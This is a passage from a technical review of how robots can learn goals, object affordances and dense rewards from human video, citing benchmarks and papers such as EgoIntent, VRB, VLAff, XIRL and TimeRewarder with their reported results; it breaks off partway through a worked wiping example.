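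Beisert and colleagues conclude that the rational explanation is wrong. The blanket result is strong evidence against it, because infants copied more when the constraint was more obvious. The smiley result is inconclusive, and the groups are small. A defender could also reply that a woman who plays ball for several minutes without using her hands starts to look as if she is avoiding them on purpose. Still, the original experiment is no longer clear proof that infants consider what else a person could have done.

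Testing whether a robot understands the purpose of an action is difficult because videos of people doing it for different reasons usually look different too. A system can give the right answers by responding only to those visual differences.

### Copying the result or copying the means

Once a robot has a goal, it can reach that goal in its own way or follow the person's steps. Researchers who study learning in animals and children call the first emulation and the second imitation. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes an experiment in which imitating meant copying a useless step.

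A person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a piece of food. Poking the top did nothing, because a barrier inside kept the stick away from the food. Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda tried both an opaque version of the box, which hid the barrier, and a clear one.

The six chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, putting a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the top hole. When they moved on to the clear box, the median fell to 6%. The other six started with the clear box, mostly ignored the top hole, and still did so when the box was opaque. Chimpanzees seem to copy a step when they can't see what it does, but skip it when they can see that it does nothing.

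Children aged three and four copied the useless step with both boxes. Because children in a pilot had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying, in the main experiment she told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. They still copied her. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) reports a similar split between chimpanzees, which mainly reproduced results, and children, who often reproduced actions. Its procedure was close to Meltzoff's.

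Researchers call this habit overimitation, and have since found it in adults and in several cultures. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) describes two main kinds of explanation. One is that deliberate actions usually have a point, so it makes sense to copy everything first and drop the useless parts later. The other is that children copy for social reasons, either to be like the person or because they think the action is a rule.

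Their own experiment supports a mixture. Children aged about five watched one adult tear up another's drawing while a third adult comforted the victim. Then either the culprit or the helper took a marble from a transparent box, adding four pointless actions such as pushing a lever that did nothing. The children copied the pointless actions equally often from both. They copied less after the other adult showed them the direct way. After that, only the children who had first watched the helper still performed the pointless actions more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

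A robot needs some emulation and some imitation. A robot that only emulated would dry the kitchen table but might splash the laptop with fast strokes. One that only imitated would keep the slow strokes but also fold the cloth in four. Huang and colleagues' system only emulates. It passes a list of facts to a planner, which works out its own movements. This is why the robot could leave the sugar box alone, but the system also loses any information about how the person acted unless an engineer has written a fact to describe it.

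The chimpanzees' rule of dropping a step only when they can see that it does nothing is sensible, but a robot often can't tell whether it can see everything a step does. A cook washes a chopping board between cutting raw chicken and slicing cucumber, and on camera the board may look much the same before and after. To a robot that knows nothing about bacteria, the washing looks as pointless as poking the top hole of the clear box.

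When a robot is unsure what a step is for, copying it needlessly is often a smaller mistake than wrongly skipping it. Suppose washing the board takes 30 seconds, and the robot estimates a 5% chance that skipping it would cause an hour of trouble. The expected loss from skipping is three minutes, so the robot should wash the board. The comparison may favor skipping steps that are hard for a robot, such as folding a wet cloth with a gripper.

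More demonstrations help here, as they did for the five-year-olds. If many people dry a table without folding the cloth, and their tables end up just as dry, the robot can infer that folding is optional. But this inference can fail when the robot doesn't see all the results. For example, it could wrongly conclude that washing a chopping board is optional, because many people skip it and the videos end before anyone falls ill.

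### How well models name a person's goal

Huang and colleagues needed a list of possible facts and software that recognised each object. A vision-language model (VLM) can name a goal without either, and three groups have measured how well VLMs do this on first-person footage.

Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) built *EgoToM*, a test of just over 1,000 multiple-choice questions about clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video from daily life. They stopped each clip at a chosen moment and asked about the camera wearer's goal, beliefs about the situation, or next action. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the correct answers from human descriptions of the whole clip, including what happened after the stopping point, and the researchers checked them. They also removed questions that language models could answer without any information about the clip.

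Models identified goals almost as well as people did. With enough context, most models picked the right goal from three options more than 80% of the time, compared with almost 90% for people. On questions about beliefs and next actions, which had four options, the best models got just over half right, while people scored 70% on beliefs and 77% on next actions. The human figures are rough because only four people took part, and the models tested are now old.

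Goals may have been easier to identify than beliefs and actions partly because of how the team built the questions. "To collect wheat bundles" is a broad goal that fits several minutes of video, and the wrong answers could be quite different activities. The wrong beliefs and actions all had to fit the true goal, so a model needed to know how far the person had got. Li and colleagues give the example of someone servicing a lawn mower. A viewer who saw the person check the oil earlier can rule out that they think the oil is low, but a viewer who sees only the mower can't.

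A person's beliefs affect which goal a robot should infer from their actions. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the near shelf is full may put a mug on a farther one without preferring it there. A robot that recognizes the person is putting away the dishes but misses this belief could still put the next mug in the wrong place.

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents another benchmark, WAGIBench, for smart glasses that would infer what their wearer wants. Its 3,477 recordings come from 348 people who acted out scripts while wearing camera glasses. In one script, the wearer puts an item in a recycling bin and then stands in front of a different type of item. The right answer is a web search on whether the second item can be recycled.

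On multiple-choice questions with similar-looking options, people scored 93% and the best model tested on the same questions scored 84%. Choosing an option was much easier than writing a goal. A second model rated each goal the models wrote as 1 for very relevant, 0.5 for borderline or 0 for irrelevant. GPT-4.1 did best with an average of 0.55, which Veerabadran and colleagues describe as producing relevant goals 55% of the time. A small model with 3 billion parameters got 72% of the multiple-choice questions right but averaged only 0.25 on written goals.

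The written answers are the better guide for a robot that has to work out an unfamiliar chore. Multiple choice is a fair test if the robot only has to choose among five things it can do. Either way, these results apply only loosely to robots, because the goals are requests to a digital assistant and about two thirds are searches.

The recordings also include sound, messages and calendars, and models did better when they had the kind of information a scenario depended on. In one case, a man said aloud that he was looking for his keys, but the speech software produced an empty transcript and the model failed to identify his goal. Engineers who remove the audio from household video may therefore lose the clearest statement of what a person is trying to do.

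*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the newest and most demanding of the three tests, divides 32 Ego4D videos into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds and ends each one just before its outcome becomes visible. A model must describe in free text what the person is trying to do right now, what role this plays in the larger task, and what they will do next. Another model compares the answers with human-written ones and scores them from 0 to 100.

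Three people answered the questions for a balanced subset of 320 steps and averaged 70.7. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, scored 53.8 on the same steps. People scored well below 100 partly because some questions have no single answer. They judged that about a third of the steps had several reasonable next actions and that the next action in another 29% was not reliably predictable.

| What the test asks for | Form of answer | People | Best model |
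|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (Li and colleagues) | one of three | almost 90% | over 80% |
| Belief (Li and colleagues) | one of four | 70% | just over 50% |
| Next actions (Li and colleagues) | one of four | 77% | just over 50% |
| Request to an assistant (Veerabadran and colleagues) | one of four | 93% | 84% |
| Immediate goal of a step (Pan and colleagues) | own words | 78.3 | 59.7 |
| Role of the step (Pan and colleagues) | own words | 73.1 | 56.2 |
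| Next action (Pan and colleagues) | own words | 60.8 | 45.5 |

Li and colleagues' finding that models identify goals nearly as well as people therefore holds for broad goals chosen from a short list. When models have to describe the goal of a single step in words, they trail people by almost 19 points. Robots need these finer goals, since a robot can't tell from "cleaning the kitchen" whether the person moved the crackers to store them.

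The tests also differ in how the right answer is established. Veerabadran and colleagues scripted the goals, so they know the right answers, but their participants were acting. The Ego4D footage shows people going about ordinary activities, and annotators, or a language model with human checkers, judged what their goals were. A high score on this footage therefore means agreement with other observers, who may have made the same mistake about what the person wanted.

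### What the models rely on

A model could name goals correctly without following what the person does, for example by recognising a garage and inferring that someone is repairing something. Pan and colleagues tested four models for this on 640 steps by changing each model's input and comparing the scores.

The models scored 34 to 41 points lower when given only the name of the scene than when given the video, so they were using what was visible in the clip, not just guessing from the setting.

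The order of events had little effect on the models' scores. When Pan and colleagues shuffled the frames of each clip, only one of the four models did significantly worse, by 2.4 points. When shown only the last frame before the cut, three of the four scored significantly higher than with the whole clip in order, by 2.7 to 7.4 points. The difference for the strongest model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, was not significant.

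Adding the 15 seconds of footage before the step significantly lowered the scores of three models, by 3.6 to 6.4 points. Part of the reason is that every model received 16 frames regardless of the video's length. With 16 seconds of video, that leaves about one frame for a one-second step, and scores fell most on the shortest steps. But a lack of frames from the current step may not explain the whole drop, because most of these models did better with one frame than with 16. Pan and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably pick out the useful parts of the earlier footage.

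In a further test, Pan and colleagues showed the models the outcome of each step, and the average score for the immediate goal rose from 49.8 to 57.6. This improvement is useful to engineers who work with complete videos, which usually show the outcome. It also suggests that the models get some of their answers by treating the visible result as the intended one.

Together, these controls suggest that the models recognise arrangements of hands and objects that indicate a goal, which is more than recognising the scene but less than inferring a purpose. For example, a hand tilting a full kettle over a mug shows that the person is about to pour, and a human viewer could also tell this without seeing the preceding seconds. Such arrangements are enough to name the goal of most steps in most kitchens.

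The last frame isn't enough when two purposes lead to the same arrangement. In the cracker-box case, it looks the same whether the person wanted to store the box or only to get it out of the way. The evidence for which they wanted is the path the box took and what happened next. A model that gains little from the order of frames is unlikely to use that evidence well. Inferring the goal from the last frame was also the approach that never succeeded in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

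Newer models do better overall, though part of the gain comes from size. On the full set of 3,014 steps, three successive generations of the open Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 33, 33 and 37. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 43, and the closed Qwen3.5-Plus, from 2026, scored 53. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo scored highest, at 55. Pan and colleagues tested 15 models, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic, and from Google only the small, fast Gemini-3.5-Flash, which scored 41, so their results are a poor guide to how high a current model could score. The finding about frame order may well remain true after the scores are out of date, because it held for the two strongest models tested, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus.

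None of the three benchmarks was designed to test whether a model can tell an intended result from an unwanted side effect. An engineer could test this by filming pairs of clips modeled on Huang and colleagues' tasks, in which the same object moves to the same place, once as part of the goal and once because it was in the way. A model that follows the action should give different answers for the two clips when it sees them in full, but not when it sees only the last frames. The clips would have to look as alike as possible in every other respect, or the model might tell them apart by an incidental visual difference, such as a blanket.

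## Learning where and how objects are meant to be handled

A robot that knows someone wants a mug on the shelf still has to work out whether to lift it by the handle or the rim. People make choices like this without thinking, and ordinary household videos show many of them. Affordance learning uses those videos to teach robots how to handle objects.

The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist James J. Gibson, who argued in 1979 that people looking at an object perceive what they could do with it, not its qualities. An affordance in this sense depends on the person as well as the object. A chair affords sitting only to somebody who can sit on it, as Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*.

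Robotics researchers needed something narrower that a program could compute from an image. Many earlier systems marked regions, for example by colouring in the handle of a mug, but a region is too imprecise to guide a robot's arm. Bahl and colleagues predicted a contact point and the path the hand takes after contact. They left out the approach to the object because a robot with a model of its own body can plan how to reach the contact point. Several newer systems also predict the grasp pose, which is how the hand or gripper is turned and shaped when it closes.

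### From a video to a prediction

Bahl and colleagues called their system VRB, for Vision-Robotics Bridge. Newer systems outperform it, but many still follow its main steps. Suppose the video comes from a head-mounted camera and shows the wearer opening a drawer.

1. Find the hand and the moment of contact. An existing detector draws boxes around the hand and the object in each frame and reports whether they are touching. VRB takes the first frame with contact.
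2. Extract the contact region. Software picks out the hand by its skin colour and keeps the points on its edge that fall inside the object's box. It then summarises them as several blurred spots, a Gaussian mixture, because a scene usually offers more than one place to take hold and an average of those places might be useless.
3. Correct for camera motion. The person's head moves towards the drawer and back, so the hand's position in the image shifts even when the hand is still. The software matches visual features between consecutive frames and calculates a homography, a transformation that lines one image up with another. A homography is exact only if the scene is flat or the camera turns on the spot, so some error remains in a real kitchen.
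4. Record the path after contact. This is the series of positions of the hand's box in the frames that follow, redrawn in the coordinates of the starting frame.
5. Move the labels to an image with no hand in it. VRB goes back to a frame from before the person reached into view and marks the contact spots and path there. If the person is always in the frame, it crops them out, or discards the frame if they are always touching something.
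6. Train a network to predict the contact spots and the path from that image.

The fifth step matters because a robot looking at a drawer will not see a human hand on it. A network trained on frames with hands could learn to find the contact by finding the hand, which would not help the robot.

In the last step, the network produces several heatmaps, in which brighter pixels mark more likely contact points. A second part of the network predicts the path as a series of shifts from the contact point. Training brings both predictions closer to the recorded contact points and path. The network's input is only a crop of the image around the contact, so that it learns to recognize a drawer handle by its appearance rather than by the room around it.

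The method needs no manual labels, so it can use large collections of video, but every mistake the hand detector makes becomes an incorrect training label.

### What a robot does with the prediction

The prediction is a position in an image, and the robot needs a position in the room. A depth camera supplies the missing distance. If *u* is the horizontal position of the pixel, *c* the centre of the image, *f* the camera's focal length in pixels and *z* the measured depth, the point lies at

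*x* = (*u* − *c*) × *z* / *f*

to the right of the camera's axis. For a pixel 320 to the right of centre, with *f* = 600 and a depth of 0.9 metres, *x* is 0.48 metres. But suppose the chosen pixel falls in the hole of a mug's handle, and the camera measures the wall 1.5 metres away. The answer is then 0.80 metres, and the gripper closes on air. The vertical position works in the same way. VRB's robot then tries a gripper angle, moves to the point, closes the gripper and follows the predicted path.

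Bahl and colleagues first used the predictions to collect practice data. A robot made 30 to 150 attempts guided by them in each of eight settings that were not in the training videos. The team then gave it a picture of the finished state, such as an open door. The robot either replayed the attempts whose results looked most like the picture or ran a policy trained on all the attempts. Averaged over both methods, it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 25% using contacts from the best earlier model and about 14% using random contacts. Success was 90% or more for doors and drawers, but only 10% to 30% for a knife.

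The predictions also helped a robot explore without a goal. It tried the suggested contacts and favoured those that changed the scene most. Although it was not shown the goal states the researchers had chosen, it reached them three to ten times as often as it did with random exploration or an earlier affordance model. In two other uses, the robot searched for actions that would reproduce a goal picture, and a reinforcement learner chose from a short list of predicted contacts and motions instead of from every possible movement.

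Whenever the robot had a specific goal, that goal came from the picture, and the affordance model narrowed down the ways to reach it.

### Hand, gripper and tool

*Text-driven Affordance Learning from Egocentric Vision* (2024) notes that VRB gives contact points without the purpose of the contact, and that it covers hands touching objects but not tools touching objects. VRB also doesn't specify how to angle the gripper. Systems from 2026 address each of these three gaps.

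In *VLAff*, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) trained one model to predict contact, grasp and motion together. Given an image and an instruction, it outputs a contact heatmap, 96 numbers describing the rotation of the wrist and 15 finger joints, and a three-dimensional path. The training set has about 204,000 episodes from first-person video. The team used software to paint over the hands in the images, so it did not need to find an earlier frame without hands.

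In real kitchens, two robots used VLAff's predictions to attempt five tasks ten times each, with no training on those tasks. They succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 52% for VidBot, the strongest earlier system, and 28% for VRB. The lead over VidBot was 34 successes to 26, which could be partly luck, and VidBot did slightly better in simulation, by 85% to 83%. The clearest difference was in picking up a kettle, where VLAff succeeded in four of ten attempts and the other methods never succeeded.

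VLAff's failures came mostly from starting to move in the wrong direction after contact. The team had already tried to prevent this by asking a general-purpose VLM for a rough starting direction, such as forwards or up. How an object will move seems harder to learn from flat images than where to touch it.

Many systems pass a predicted contact point to a separate grasp-planning program, which may not find a good grasp there. *RoboPCA* (Xiao, Wang and Chen, 2026) predicts the point and the gripper's orientation together. For each training image, it reconstructs the person's hand in 3D and works out which two fingers do most of the gripping. The direction the palm faces and the line between those two fingers give an orientation for a two-fingered gripper.

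Trained on only about 10,000 images, RoboPCA succeeded in 83% of 90 real trials across nine tasks, compared with 67% for the best alternative. In simulation, with 25 attempts at each of ten tasks, the rates were 65% and 47%. When Xiao and colleagues kept RoboPCA's contact points but took the orientation from a separate grasp planner, success on five simulated tasks fell from 61% to 50%, and on opening a microwave from 32% to 8%. This is good evidence that predicting contact points and orientation together helps. The experiments don't test motion after contact, because the team supplied those movements for every method.

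Tools need a different description, because when someone cuts an apple, how the blade meets the apple matters more than how the hand grips the knife. *BridgeACT* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes every action with a tool and a target, in this case the knife and the apple. When someone opens an oven, the tool is the hand, which the gripper later replaces, and the target is the oven. The model predicts how points on both the tool and the target will move, so it can learn how one moves relative to the other. Relative motion is also more stable in first-person video, where every turn of the head moves both objects across the image.

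Han and colleagues trained the model on more than 3,000 videos of people and used no robot demonstrations. An existing program chooses the grasp. The robot then finds the rotation and shift that best match the predicted movement of the points, starts to move, looks again and recalculates. The table compares its successes in ten tries at each task with those of two earlier systems.

| System | Pick up cup | Place cup | Open oven | Close oven | Pour water | Cut fruit |
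|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeACT | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| General Flow | 10 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| ReKep | 5 | 4 | not reported | not reported | 2 | 0 |

BridgeACT beat General Flow on five tasks, even though it had to grasp the object itself. General Flow doesn't plan grasps, so the team put the object in the gripper before each of its attempts. BridgeACT usually failed only the two tasks that depend on one object acting on another. It succeeded at cutting three times in ten with unfamiliar objects and twice in ten in unfamiliar scenes. Han and colleagues say that rotation and fine control remain difficult to transfer from human video.

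### Adapting human contacts to a gripper

Affordances depend on the body, as Gibson pointed out, which is a problem for any robot that copies where people touch objects. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this problem in *ART*. They had annotators paint 3D models of 2,137 objects to show where a person would touch each one to grasp it, or to push, drag or tilt it in four directions. They then simulated attempts with a two-fingered gripper to find where it could touch the same objects and succeed.

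The two regions overlapped surprisingly little. The area they shared was at best a little over 30% of the total area they covered, and it fell below 20% when the team counted only the gripper's most reliable contacts. People can press a whole hand against one side of a box, for example, whereas a gripper needs two opposite points to squeeze.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network, ART, to convert the human region into a gripper region. One part of the network learns to discard places the gripper can't use. Another rebuilds what is left into a pattern that suits the gripper, such as a pair of opposite points. They tested it on a real arm with 12 objects and 2,400 trials, 480 for each of five methods:

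- With the human regions used unchanged, the robot succeeded 58.3% of the time.
- With the same network trained without any human regions, it succeeded 70.8% of the time.
- With ART, it succeeded 86.5% of the time.

Converting human contacts therefore worked better than ignoring them, and copying them directly worked worst. The human regions helped most with unfamiliar objects. On the four objects that were not in the dataset, ART succeeded in 89% of trials and the network without human regions in 59%. On the other eight, the rates were 85% and 77%. However, the annotators painted these regions carefully on clean 3D models, and regions extracted from video would contain more errors.

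Affordance labels can also make human video more useful for training a whole policy. *AffordanceWAM* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated household tasks, using models that learned to predict future video frames. Adding human video to the robot data lowered success from 57.3% to 55.1%, but raised it from 63.7% to 69.4% when the models also learned to predict the relevant object and where to interact with it. A likely reason is that raw video contains many changes that don't matter for control, and the labels identify the ones that do.

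### One knife, three purposes

The right way to hold an object also depends on what the holder is about to do. Consider a robot with a metal gripper and an ordinary kitchen knife:

| Purpose | Where to hold it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a cucumber | By the handle, edge down | The blade moves down and forwards through the cucumber |
| Wash the knife | By the handle, edge facing away from the sponge | The knife stays still while the sponge moves along the blade |
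| Hand it to someone | By the flat of the blade, with the handle free | The handle moves towards the person, and the gripper lets go once they have hold of it |

Cutting with a knife and washing it use the same contact but different motions. Handing it over uses a different contact, which depends on the body of whoever is holding it, since a robot's metal fingers can safely hold a blade that many people would rather not touch.

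A model that sees only an image of the knife has to combine these purposes. Its prediction amounts to

P(contact | image) = Σ P(contact | image, purpose) × P(purpose | image)

where the sum runs over the possible purposes. The first factor is about knives, hands and grippers, and video can teach a good deal of it. The second is how often people in the training footage had each purpose when the scene looked like this.

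Suppose 90 of 100 knife clips show cutting and 8 show washing, all with the knife held by the handle, while 2 show someone handing the knife over by the blade. The model gives the handle a probability of 98%, which matches the footage. But when someone wants the knife passed to them, the handle is always the wrong place to hold it. More footage with the same mix of purposes would only make the 98% estimate more precise.

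Bahl and colleagues recognised the problem, giving the example of a cup that someone picks up differently to pour it into the sink than to take a sip. VRB's several heatmaps can include an unusual grasp, but they don't indicate when the robot should use it. VLAff and RoboPCA take an instruction, which may state the purpose, but "pick up the knife" fits all three rows of the table. Even "pass me the knife" helps only if the training data contain enough handovers for the model to learn that the grasp is different.

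None of the robot tests of these systems compared how a robot holds the same object for use, washing and handing over. ART's test comes closest, because the predicted contact on an object changes with the action. But those actions are physical movements such as pushing and dragging, and someone else has to decide which one serves the purpose.

An affordance model can therefore predict which parts of an object a robot can hold, how the object moves and what people usually do with it, but not whether anyone wants that done now. In the scene with the spilled water, a model could correctly predict how to handle the cloth, the pen and the laptop, even though only the cloth is needed to dry the table. A robot that learns from video has to infer what people want, and a mistaken inference will lead it to do the wrong thing even if its affordance predictions are accurate. If it wrongly concludes that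 the cracker box belonged in storage, those predictions will help it put the box away.

### How the predictions fail

A robot that mistakes typical use for wanted use can still look competent. It opens the drawer smoothly, though nobody asked it to, and a test that counts drawer openings will score this as a success. An engineer can catch the mistake by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. If the instruction is about the mug above the drawer but the predicted contact stays on the drawer, the model is predicting typical use regardless of the instruction. VRB's exploration method makes this behaviour more likely because it favours common human actions that change the scene a lot. That is useful for practice in a laboratory but would be a nuisance in someone's home.

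Because of the embodiment gap, a robot's contacts can agree closely with human ones while its success rate stays low, because it slips, collides with something or never closes its grasp. Oh and colleagues used VLAff's predictions to guide a real robot learning to open a fridge, and their results hint at which human information transfers best. The robot never learned the task without the contact heatmap. Removing the human grasp pose mattered much less, which the team attributed to the difference between hands and grippers. RoboPCA's results suggest that the overall orientation of a grasp can still transfer, even if the arrangement of the fingers doesn't.

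Hidden contact points leave gaps in the training data. In *HOC2R*, Yu, López and Cruz (2026) marked the contact points in 210 frames from 30 tasks that people performed with two fingers. Of the 123 frames with contact, 39 showed only one of the two contact points because something hid the other.

A second hand in view can cause larger errors. Yu and colleagues adapted VRB's method of extracting contacts and tested it on seven new recordings. Its average error was between 21 and 28 pixels on the six recordings with one hand. On the seventh, in which one hand moved a pencil while the other rested in view, the error was 166 pixels, because the method could attach the contact to the resting hand. Their own system reduced this to 30 pixels or less, but it had to be given the frames that contained contact. When it had to detect those frames itself, it missed 63 of the 129.

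Unusual-looking hands are a problem too. Another extraction method failed to detect the blue hands in any of the 210 frames. It might also fail on footage of someone washing up in rubber gloves.

An engineer can often spot these errors before the robot moves, because they leave gaps or sudden jumps in the extracted path. Yu and colleagues rejected any path with too many of them. In six robot trials that started with the object already in the gripper, this check stopped four of the paths from the VRB-style method and two from their own. Their method succeeded three times and the VRB-style method once, though six trials are too few to estimate the difference well. The check might pass a path that follows the wrong hand, because a resting hand can produce a smooth track.

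Predictions are less accurate for objects that are rare in the training data, though they may look just as plausible. When Zhang and colleagues tested ART on categories of object it had not trained on, the overlap between its most confident predictions and the correct gripper contacts fell from 56% to 30%. Bahl and colleagues found that VRB grasped unusual objects such as staplers better than earlier models did, but this doesn't show that it grasped them as well as common ones.

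More human video may help only once it covers enough different objects and interactions. When You et al. varied the amount of video, the first 60% raised success by 1.5 percentage points and the remaining 40% by another 4.2. They suggest that the smaller amounts covered too few objects and ways of interacting with them.

An average score can hide poor performance on rare objects, so it helps to keep whole categories out of training and report their results separately, as Zhang and colleagues did. That still wouldn't reveal the problem with the knife, because knives are common in kitchen footage but people handing them over by the blade may not be. Testing for that problem also requires keeping particular combinations of object and purpose out of training.

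## Turning human video into a reward

Even if a robot can predict how a drawer opens, it needs a reward to tell whether its last movement brought the task closer to completion. The reward leaves the robot free to choose its movements. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person would probably scoop up all five at once, but a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. If the robot were rewarded for getting pens into the cup, it could practise until it found a method that suited its gripper.

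Learning by practice takes time, and a reward given only for success is often too rare to learn from, because an untrained robot may never succeed. Engineers therefore want a dense reward, which scores every step.

Most methods for learning a dense reward from human video assume that the people filmed are competent, and that later frames of a clip are therefore closer to the finished task than earlier ones. Unlike inverse planning, these methods don't weigh up possible goals. The best-known ones date from 2021 to 2024 and are no longer the strongest, but newer systems reuse their parts and repeat some of their mistakes.

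### Checking whether two clips show the same task

The simplest question to ask about a robot's attempt is whether it shows the same task as a human video. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network called DVD to answer it. The network takes two clips and outputs a number *R* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that they show the same task. For a clip *d*, a second clip *d*⁺ of the same task and a clip *d*⁻ of a different one, training maximises the average of

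log *R*(*d*, *d*⁺) + log(1 − *R*(*d*, *d*⁻))

The human clips came from Something-Something, a collection of about 220,000 short videos of people performing 174 basic actions. Some training pairs put a human clip with a robot clip, so the network had to learn what the two had in common. To choose its actions, the robot used another model to predict the video each of many action sequences would produce. It then carried out the sequence whose predicted video best matched a human clip of the task.

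Chen and colleagues tested DVD on a real arm in an unfamiliar scene, with 20 attempts at closing a toy kitchen door and 20 at moving a tissue box. When DVD's training data included human clips of six tasks, the robot succeeded in 27 of the 40 attempts. It succeeded in 11 when the data had only robot clips, and in 10 when it moved randomly. Adding human clips of more tasks didn't improve the results further. The robot succeeded 20 times with nine tasks and 19 times with twelve.

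DVD can reward failed attempts because its negative examples are clips of other tasks, not failed attempts at the same task. A robot that pushes a door almost shut, or shuts it and breaks the handle, still looks more like someone closing a door than someone doing another task. The method also needs some robot demonstrations and a task label for every human clip, and Chen and colleagues tried it only on coarse tasks.

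RoboCLIP later made a similar comparison, using a pretrained video-and-language model to score a robot's attempt against a reference. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested RoboCLIP on simulated tasks and found that it struggled with the longer ones.

### Measuring the distance to the finished state

XIRL scores individual frames instead of whole clips. It trains a network φ that turns each frame into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding. Frames from the same stage of a task should get similar embeddings, whoever or whatever is performing it. The training method, temporal cycle-consistency, needs no labels:

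1. Take a frame from one clip, say frame 20.
2. Find the most similar frames in a clip of a different person or robot, and average their embeddings, giving more weight to closer matches.
3. Find the frames in the first clip that are most similar to this average, and calculate their average frame number, μ.
4. Adjust the network to reduce (μ − 20)², so that the search returns to the frame where it started.

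The reward for a state *s* is then

*r*(*s*) = −‖φ(*s*) − *g*‖² / κ

where *g* is the average embedding of the last frames of all the clips, and κ sets the scale. The reward approaches zero as the scene comes to look like a finished task.

Zakka and colleagues tested this on a flat simulated sweeping task with four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper. The longest stick swept everything up in less than half the time the gripper needed. Each body learned the task faster with a reward learned from the other three than with the other learned rewards. Real videos of people also helped a simulated arm learn to push an object, but the team did not train a real robot.

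XIRL assumes that every clip ends in success. The 2024 paper *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* examines what happens when some don't. The goal *g* causes a different problem because it contains everything the last frames have in common, including side effects. For example, if people always leave the wet cloth in the sink, that becomes part of the goal.

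A robot can also earn reward for getting near an object without achieving anything. In one test, an arm collided with a drawer it was supposed to open and still earned a partial reward for approaching it. Zakka and colleagues consider this an advantage because a reward given only for success stayed at zero. The partial reward helps a robot find the drawer early in training, but the robot could also get stuck there. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) kept the same kind of reward, based on the squared distance to an average goal.

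### Using time as the label

VIP, which Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, trained on first-person videos from Ego4D, needs only one picture of the desired result. Its training treats every frame before the end of a clip as costing one point. The distance between a frame's embedding and that of the last frame therefore comes to reflect how many frames remain, with distant ones discounted. For a frame *o* and a goal picture *g*,

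*V*(*o*, *g*) = −‖φ(*o*) − φ(*g*)‖

and the reward for a step is *V* after the step minus *V* before it. These differences cancel along a path, as in potential shaping, so a robot gains nothing by moving away from the goal and back again.

In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, a planner using VIP's reward succeeded about 30% of the time in the easier setting, and about 45% with a larger search. On a real arm, the team used the reward to decide which steps of about 20 robot demonstrations mattered most. In ten attempts at each task, the resulting policies closed a drawer ten times (compared with five for ordinary imitation with the same network), pushed a bottle nine times (compared with five), placed a toy melon six times (compared with one) and folded a towel nine times (compared with two).

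VIP assumes that people head straight for the goal. It also compares whole pictures, so a robot can earn some of the reward by moving its arm to match its position in the goal picture.

Rank2Reward, by Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, uses only the order of the frames. It learns a score *u* for each frame so that the probability of frame *i* coming later than frame *j* is

exp(*u*ᵢ) / (exp(*u*ᵢ) + exp(*u*ⱼ))

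This is the noisy-choice formula for comparisons, but the labels come from the order of events in time instead of a human judge. The length of the gaps between events doesn't matter, so a person who stops to think doesn't distort the labels much. But the method assumes that every step of a demonstration makes progress.

A ranking learned only from successful clips can give high scores to states that nobody demonstrated. Yang, Tjia and colleagues saw this in a simulated maze, where some areas the experts had never visited scored highly. They added a classifier *D* that estimates how likely a frame is to come from the demonstrations and not from the robot's practice. The final reward is

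log *p* + α(log *D* − log(1 − *D*))

where *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*)) and α sets the weight of the classifier. On a real arm, the robot learned to sweep every object off a table, whereas one with a classifier but no ranking left 60% of them.

The classifier makes human video harder to use because it could distinguish people from robots just by detecting a hand. The team lists this embodiment gap as an unsolved limitation.

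TimeRewarder, a later system from Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, predicts how far apart two frames are in time. For frames *u* and *v* of a clip with *T* frames, the label is

*d* = (*v* − *u*) / (*T* − 1)

so it is positive if *v* comes later and negative if it comes earlier. The pairs in reverse order serve as examples of losing progress. Training uses neighbouring frames more often than distant ones, because the robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance between two neighbouring frames.

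Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of robot-arm exercises. With 100 videos of scripted robots per task and a signal for success, the robot learned nine of the tasks almost perfectly. The method also beat a handwritten dense reward on nine tasks. For three tasks, they replaced all but one of the simulated robot videos with 20 videos of people performing a real-world version. Neither source worked well alone, but together they raised success substantially.

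Without training on reversed pairs, the reward gave partial credit for failed grasps, and performance fell sharply on two tasks where such failures are common. In another example, a robot made the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward gave it credit, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot made meaningful contact.

### Scoring a ten-second wipe by hand

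Suppose a person takes ten seconds to wipe a coffee stain off a counter. They grasp a cloth at one second and lay it on the left edge of the stain at two seconds. Then they make six one-second strokes, alternating right and left, and each stroke removes a sixth of the stain. The counter is clean at eight seconds, and the cloth is in the sink at ten.

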